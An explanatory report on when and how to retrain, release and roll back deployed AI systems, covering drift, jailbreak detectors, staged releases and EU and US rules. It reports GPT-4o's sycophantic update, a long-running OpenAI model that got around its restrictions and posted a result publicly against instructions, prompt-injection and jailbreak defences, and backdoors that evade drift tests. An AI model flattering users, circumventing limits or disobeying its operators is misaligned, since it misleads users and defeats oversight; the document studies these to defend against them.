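A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/d)

With C = $20,000 and d = $100, the best interval is 20 days. Retraining and the growing loss then each cost $1,000 a day on average, for a total of $2,000. If the average fraud costs $80, d = $100 means the filter misses 1.25 more frauds each day than the day before, until it is retrained. The operator can estimate d by training a model on old data and measuring its losses in each later month.

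The estimate of d needn't be very accurate. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the retraining interval is off by only a factor of two. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 days would cost $2,500 a day, 25% more than the optimum, and retraining every 30 days would cost about $2,170 a day.

Label delay adds a cost the formula leaves out. If the newest usable example is 45 days old at retraining, the filter starts each cycle 45 days behind. At $100 a day for each day of age, this adds $4,500 a day, more than twice the cost the schedule controls. The delay doesn't change the best interval, which is still 20 days, but faster labels would save more than changing the schedule. Getting outcomes ten days sooner would save up to $1,000 a day.

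The formula assumes that losses grow steadily, which isn't true when shifts are sudden. Suppose the filter works well for about 200 days at a time, and then a change costs $1,000 a day until the operator retrains on data from after the change. The daily loss grows by an average of $5 a day, so the formula gives a retraining interval of 89 days. That schedule costs about $670 a day, including the losses while the operator waits 45 days for outcomes and then for the next scheduled retraining.

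If an alarm signaled each change, the operator could retrain once, 45 days later, at an average cost of $325 a day. Every false alarm that leads to retraining costs another $20,000, so the alarm is cheaper than the schedule if there are at most three false alarms per real change. These figures are slightly optimistic because the first day's outcomes would probably be too few to learn from.

### Schedules and triggers in experiments

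A drift alarm doesn't account for the cost of retraining. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) propose forecasting the accuracy of both the current model and possible replacements from a short record of past versions. Their method retrains if doing so lowers a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, one that the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

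The table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. Getting every prediction in a period wrong costs one unit. Retraining costs 0.1 units when it is cheap and 0.9 when it is expensive.

| Policy | Retrainings when cheap | Total cost when cheap | Retrainings when expensive | Total cost when expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
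| Fixed interval chosen from past data | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Forecast of costs | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The drift alarm triggered retraining too rarely when it was cheap and too often when it was expensive. The forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets across a range of retraining costs, though its developers ran the comparison and results varied considerably between trials. With any trigger, the operator has to set the sensitivity according to what retraining costs.

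Some triggers fire so often that they amount to a fixed schedule. When Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues applied a standard drift test to all the features of their disk data, it triggered retraining in all 25 periods. Their more selective test triggered it in 23.4 periods on average, which saved only about 6% of the labels. Retraining every period raised the model's AUROC only from 90% to 91%, so the more important question may have been whether to retrain at all. The gain was larger for computing jobs, from 83% to 87%.

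In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared four policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a default-prediction model on loans issued before 2010, then followed it year by year to 2018. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and recalibration at 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

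| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 60.8% | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 60.8% | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 66.1% | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update when drift and errors pass set limits | 64.1% | 3.2 points | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement in ranking with one retraining and two recalibrations. At the stated unit costs, these updates should total 7 units, so the reported 12 probably includes the initial training, which the total for the policy that never updated leaves out. Recalibration alone improved the probabilities but not the ranking, as expected. It also made the model's reliability fluctuate more from year to year than leaving the model unchanged did.

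Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered policy had the smallest fluctuations, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also chose the policy's limits using the same nine years on which they tested it, which an operator can't do in advance. And they assume that each year's defaults are known by the following year, although borrowers can default much later. The results are a good reason to try recalibration and selective retraining, but they don't show that the same limits would work on new loans.

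### Continuous updating

If each retraining cost only $50, the formula for the best interval would give one day. Continuous updating therefore suits systems with cheap updates and fast feedback, such as Cursor's code suggestions, which users accept or reject within seconds. The $50 would have to cover testing as well as training, and cheaper training doesn't make testing cheaper.

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) presents a continuously updated forecaster whose accuracy guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. After each outcome, the method adjusts so that its errors don't stay correlated with any of a set of simple predictors. After T forecasts, its average squared error exceeds that of the best fixed combination of those predictors by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. Shrinking this gap tenfold may therefore take 100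 times as many forecasts.

That guarantee is relative, so if no combination of the simple predictors works well, the forecaster may not either. A separate guarantee of low error requires the predictors to do better than guessing on every broad selection of cases. The method also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, so it doesn't suit a system with a long label delay, such as the fraud filter. Hourly updates would mostly retrain that filter on old data.

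### Which data to use

Recent data match current conditions better, while a longer history gives more examples. Suppose the operator wants to estimate the fraud rate p for one kind of payment, with n payments a day and a rate that drifts by δ a day. Averaging over the last W days gives an estimate that is out of date by δW/2 and has a random variance of p(1 − p)/(nW). Leaving label delay aside, the expected squared error is lowest at

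W = [2p(1 − p)/(nδ²)]^(1/3)

If 5% of one kind of payment is fraudulent and the rate drifts by 0.01 percentage points a day, the best training window is about 36 days with 200 such payments a day, but 168 days with two a day. A window that suits common payments is therefore too short for rare ones. The operator can instead train on a long history and give older examples less weight, reducing it more slowly for rare kinds of payment. If the weight halves every 90 days, a payment from 180 days ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. A window shorter than a year also omits part of the seasonal cycle, such as the previous December.

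Cases that the system got wrong are valuable but shouldn't replace the rest of the training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this with a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on all the new data, but 97.8% when retrained only on the half it was least sure about. That was slightly less than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. The detector was labelling its own training data, and its labels are probably least reliable on uncertain cases.

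Oversampling the errors also distorts the model's predicted probabilities. If the operator keeps every fraudulent payment but only a tenth of the genuine ones, a payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of about 34%. Giving each remaining genuine payment a weight of 10 corrects this.

For an agent to learn from a failed run, the run has to be paired with a better action, as in DAgger. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the learner began a task alone and the expert took over partway, which did better than copying the expert's successful runs. An operator might do something similar with a live failure by restoring the state just before the mistake and having an expert finish the task.

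### Catastrophic forgetting

When a model trains only on new data, it may lose what it learned from old data, even if it could have learned both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a simple filter adds a weight w₁ to a payment's score if the payment belongs to a run of small charges at an unfamiliar merchant, and a weight w₂ if the merchant is a transport company. At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the filter gives every payment in such a run a score of 1.

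When the buses start to charge by the ride, the operator retrains the filter only on bus payments, which should score 0. Both weights contribute to a bus payment's score, so each training step lowers both by the same amount, until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Bus payments now score 0, but a thief's test charges at other merchants score only 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have given the correct scores, 0 for bus payments and 1 for the test charges.

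Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. If the operator adds some of the old thefts, training ends with weights of 1 and −1, because no other weights fit both kinds of payment. A small share of old examples is enough in this case, though training takes longer. Where old and new examples do conflict, replay only produces a compromise between them, so the operator should remove old examples whose answers are no longer right.

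Language models can forget their safety training in this way, because the new data rarely contain harmful requests. There is evidence, including Shao and colleagues' tests, that harmless training can weaken safety behaviour, but it doesn't show how much replay is needed to prevent this. The operator can train versions with, say, 1%, 5% and 20% old examples, and compare their refusals and their performance on the new task.

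An operator who fine-tunes another company's model usually doesn't have the data used for the model's safety training. The operator can instead collect the original model's answers to a range of harmful and borderline requests, check them, and replay them during fine-tuning. The borderline requests matter because if all the replayed answers are refusals, the model may learn to refuse too much.

Changing fewer weights limits what an update can overwrite but does not protect against wrong labels. Piet and colleagues froze their model and trained only a small classifier on top. Weekly retraining on human labels raised the classifier's detection rate from 96.4% to 99.9%, but retraining on its own labels lowered the rate to 95.6%.

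### How long a patch lasts

Retraining against attackers differs from adapting to ordinary drift, because attackers look for a way around each update. Suppose an attack causes $2,000 of harm a day, a patch costs $20,000, and attackers need 14 days to get around it. The patch prevents $28,000 of harm, which is more than it costs. If attackers need only seven days, it prevents $14,000, which is less. A $1,000 rule that works for as long as the patch is worthwhile in both cases, so cheap, fast patches can be useful even if attackers soon get around them.

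Piet and colleagues used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated February to December 2023, to measure how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period, while a detector retrained weekly caught 99.7%, whether people or the detector itself labelled the new data.

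Self-labelling worked much worse when the detector started with only one week of human labels. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | Human labels | The detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |

The retraining interval hardly mattered when the detector learned from human labels, but when it learned from its own, it had to retrain often enough to recognise each small change before the next one. The test also assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. An attacker who did could send prompts that the detector wrongly labels as harmless, and its next version would learn from those wrong labels.

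### New attacks and rapid patches

Retraining on known attacks generalized poorly to new kinds. Piet and colleagues tested a retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data, both of which add specially constructed text to a request. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% for one method and 14% for the other.

A slower check caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has already produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and tests whether the rest of the prompt makes a model answer those too. Because it tests for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording, it can find new kinds of jailbreak for the next retraining, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer.

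One example of a new attack may be enough to block similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variations per strategy, and the best defence used them to train a filter that checks incoming requests. This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests.

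The reduction was more than 15-fold for unseen variants of those strategies. One variant hid the request in Morse code when the defence had examples only of other codes. These were still versions of known strategies, so the result doesn't contradict the detector's poor performance on new kinds of attack. The tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and assumed that the operator would notice successful jailbreaks afterwards.

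After a 240-fold reduction in its success rate, an attack that used to work half the time still works 0.2% of the time, so the operator needs to limit repeated attempts as well as patch.

Developers try to anticipate attackers by generating attacks themselves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unseen ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much broader range of automated attacks. OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injections, and describes a continuing cycle of finding attacks and patching them. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

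## Checking an update, and stopping or reversing it

An update can improve a system on average and still break things that used to work. If an operator runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the new version may still fail on some cases that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
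| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update corrects errors in 3% of all cases and introduces errors in another 2%, so half of the new version's 400 errors are ones the old version didn't make. If the operator had tested the two versions on separate samples, it would have seen only the net gain of one percentage point.

The errors an update introduces often cost more than the ones it corrects. People who have used a system for months know where it fails and check those cases, but they have no reason to check the cases it has always got right. If an update corrects 300 errors per 10,000 cases and introduces 200, and each corrected error saves $10 while each new one costs $20, the update saves $3,000 and loses $4,000.

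The new errors may also fall on one group. If one kind of customer accounts for 500 cases, including all 200 new errors and none of the corrections, accuracy for those customers could fall from 95% to 55% while the overall score rises. With a language model, some of the changes are due to chance. If 150 cases go from right to wrong between two runs of the old version, the update probably accounts for only about 50 of the 200.

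An update can cause errors in other systems too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital with several linked AI systems. One predicts a patient's risk before surgery, and others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's developer recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means something different, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The operator has to test every system that uses the updated system's output.

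### Four stages of release

| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression tests | The return of known failures | Failures that nobody has thought of |
| Comparison on live traffic | Disagreements on current inputs, and faulty data feeds | Anything caused by acting on the new answers |
| Release to a small share of users | Users' reactions, and common harms | Rare harms |
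| Wider release | Rarer harms, and effects of scale | Harms that take months to appear |

Regression tests are a fixed set of cases that every version must get right. They should include an example of each corrected failure, and the operator should report failed cases separately from the average score. Developers who see the same tests before every release gradually tune the system to pass them, so it helps to keep some cases hidden.

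In the next stage, called shadow mode, the new version runs on live inputs while the system acts only on the old version's answers. If two versions of the fraud filter disagree on 200 of a day's 100,000 payments, investigators need only examine those 200, because the others can't show which version is better. When the old version blocks a payment that the new one would pass, the outcome remains unknown unless the payment is in the random share that the operator lets through.

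Shadow mode works less well for agents. After the two versions first disagree, the old version's action determines what happens next, so the new version is responding to situations it might never have reached on its own. Running the new agent in a copy of its environment avoids this, but no customers or outside systems respond to it there.

Releasing an update to a small share of users limits the damage it can do. Suppose the new filter would wrongly block 100 extra payments a day, and the operator needs eight days to notice and reverse the update. A full release would cause 800 wrongful blocks, and a release to 1% of accounts would cause about eight. But a small group provides less evidence. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance that it harms anyone is 39% in a group of 5,000 and over 99% in a group of 50,000.

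The operator should choose the accounts at random, since volunteers may use the system differently. Even then, the groups can affect each other. A thief whose cards fail under the new version may move to accounts on the old one, which makes the new version look better than it is.

### A stopping rule set in advance

A team that has worked on an update for months can usually explain away bad results. It is easier to agree beforehand which results will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

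Suppose the accounts in the first group normally make 40 complaints a week, and the operator decides to reverse the update if there are 60 within the first week. If complaints arrive independently, an update that doesn't change the complaint rate has about a 0.2% chance of reaching 60. An update that doubles complaints has a 99% chance, but one that raises them by a quarter has only a 9% chance. The operator can check as often as it likes without causing more false alarms, because a running count only goes up. A single severe harm, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, should stop the release regardless of the count.

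This rule, like the four stages, is poor at catching slow harms. A customer may put up with several wrongful blocks before leaving. A person may take months to become dependent on an assistant's approval, and a feedback loop may need several retrainings to do noticeable damage. If all four stages take six weeks, they can't reveal a harm that begins in the third month.

One remedy is to leave a random 1% of users on the old version for six months and compare them with everyone else. Those users go without the improvements, and the operator has to maintain two versions. It doesn't suit security patches, since attackers could keep exploiting the old weakness on those accounts. It is also hard to combine with very frequent updates. A developer that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would release 33 more before it had watched the first for a week.

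### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, passed most of OpenAI's checks, but OpenAI had to reverse it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

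For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI has seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that they do so broadly.

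Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test (a comparison between randomly chosen groups) seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers and released the update.

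The A/B test wasn't an independent check, because its measures included the same kind of ratings that training had just begun to use as a reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test. An operator needs at least one measure that the system wasn't trained to improve.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A slower release would have exposed fewer of them, but a small group might not have revealed the problem, since the A/B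 test hadn't.

In that first account, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The later account added changes to the release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Release tests include sycophancy, and hands-on testers' opinions count for more.
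- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Both accounts come from OpenAI. Neither gives the test scores or the number of people in the A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning signs were.

### Pausing a model that works for long periods

In 2026, OpenAI found problems with another model before its public release because it had first given access to a limited group of its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and it sometimes found ways around limits on what it was allowed to do. The tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Controls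 that approved or blocked single actions could also miss it, as could monitors that judge one request at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to let the work continue.

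OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention since then.

The account gives no detection rates, and replaying known incidents provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay with no failures may have been partly luck. Still, the order of events is a good model for operators: restricted access, close monitoring, an early stop, and a restart only after the repair was tested on the original failures.

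### What a rollback must cover

Restoring the old weights may not restore the old system, because its prompts, memory or tools may have changed too. An operator has to save matching versions of all the parts that change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list having no rollback as a typical weakness of deployment and maintenance.

| Part | What to restore or remove | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
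| Weights | The last version that passed its tests | The faulty behaviour continues |
| Prompts and thresholds | The settings used with those weights | The old model misreads instructions written for the new one, or the filter blocks at the wrong score |
| Memory | Entries that the faulty version wrote or altered | The old model repeats the faulty version's mistakes |
| Training data | Outputs and user ratings collected from the faulty version | The next retraining brings the fault back |
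| Tools and data formats | Versions that the old model can use | The old model stops working or makes broken calls |

After the GPT-4o rollback, for example, users' approving ratings of flattering replies would still have been in the logs. A developer that trained on those ratings could have recreated the problem.

Memory is harder to restore than weights, because an earlier copy lacks the legitimate entries made since. If each entry is labeled with the version that wrote it, the operator can keep the legitimate entries and review only the suspect ones. The operator should also test the old model with the memory it will now read, since in AgingBench changing the model sometimes made an agent lose many of its stored facts.

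A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. If the update closed a weakness that attackers were using, the operator may need to block those attacks with a separate rule before rolling back. An old fraud filter will also match current payments less closely than it did when it was replaced. Switching the system off or restricting what it may do is sometimes safer than rolling back.

The operator should practise the rollback before each release, because it might not otherwise discover that the old version can't read the new data. Someone on duty should be able to start a rollback without a meeting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that an insider with privileged access could prevent a rollback, which is a reason to divide control over saved versions among several people.

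### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback can't reverse actions outside the system, just as an agent's rewinding can't. It also doesn't change decisions people have already made on the system's advice, and attackers keep whatever they learned from the faulty version.

For example, OpenAI reports that its long-running model found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public competition. OpenAI had told it to report the result only internally, but it followed the competition's instructions and posted the method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One came from another company's model, Opus 4.7, which had read the posting and used the method. The disclosure seems to have done little harm, but it could not be undone, and neither could a leak of a password or medical record.

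An operator that logs which version took each action and whom it affected can refund customers, correct records and warn the people concerned after a faulty update. For irreversible actions, a delay before they take effect may help more than a fast rollback. For example, an operator that holds an agent's outgoing payments for an hour can cancel them if it notices a fault in that time.

### The rules on updates in the United States

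Regulators have to decide which updates need fresh approval. Developers would leave out-of-date systems in use if they needed approval for every retraining, but if updates never needed it, the system in use would soon differ from the one regulators approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers of medical devices get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing submission for each one.

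For instance, a plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on recent patients, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed test set. The same software used to predict kidney failure would be a different product and would presumably fall outside the plan. The guidance also describes when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

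The FDA issued the final guidance on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The FDA's review of each plan is therefore a more important safeguard than the guidance.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, these systems need a new conformity assessment (a check that they meet the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the provider must also have had those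 changes assessed at that time.

Developers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their systems' future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must monitor high-risk systems after release under a written plan. This helps them deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn, according to a passage of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The passage also requires a way of reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, to the authorities.

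The dates have changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
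| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The postponement does not cover the articles on new assessments and monitoring, which still apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so these duties probably have little practical effect before then.

Other high-risk systems already in use when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason not to update old systems, even when an update would make them safer.

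It is also unclear which updates count as substantial. CERRE lists three borderline cases from a hiring system: retraining on the latest year of applications, which slightly changes accuracy across demographic groups; lowering the shortlist cut-off; and replacing the underlying model with a newer one. The Commission was still preparing guidelines when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input for the paper's series, though the paper states that they did not influence its conclusions. For medical devices that keep learning, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act's requirements fit with existing device rules.

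An update's effects need to be tested whatever its legal category. CERRE concludes that the hospital's recalibration would probably not be a substantial modification if the developer had planned it in advance, even though it might make the ward alarm worse.

### Limiting drift from the tested version

For systems that change too often to approve each update separately, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds. A system would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

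Each update has to be compared with the tested version, because a slow change can pass every comparison with the previous version. Tests on a stream of inputs can miss slow changes in the same way. If each update lowered a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by half a percentage point, the rate would fall from 99% to 89% after 20 updates, which takes about four days at one update every five hours.

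Deciding what to measure is harder. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Swapping two units inside a neural network, together with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every answer the same, while a tiny change in one weight can reverse the decision on every payment that scores close to the threshold. Comparing weights also doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the system. In Shao and colleagues' coding agent, refusals fell by almost half as memory accumulated, although the weights did not change.

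The operator can instead compare the two versions' answers, but the result depends on which requests are in the test. Suppose a test contains 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A version that starts to comply with all ten differs from the tested version on 0.01% of requests, while a version that only greets users differently may differ on all of them. It helps to limit changes separately for each kind of request and allow almost none on dangerous ones. No test can cover every request, though, and a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test would not show up in the comparison.

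The Oxford Martin post also suggests examining the model's internals. If researchers knew which features produce refusals, the operator could check after each update whether those features were intact, and might find damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model that doesn't change, and the post acknowledges that no mature methods exist for tracking such features while a model learns.

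An adaptive system is meant to drift to some extent. A fraud filter that stayed close to its tested version would miss new kinds of fraud, so a single limit on total change would either block useful learning or be too loose to prevent harm. Operators can already set narrower limits on behavior that should stay the same, such as refusals of dangerous requests, the actions an agent may take without permission, and the error rate for each group of customers. When a version exceeds one of these limits, the operator should keep measuring change against the old reference version until the new one passes a full evaluation. Otherwise, the limit will move with the drift.
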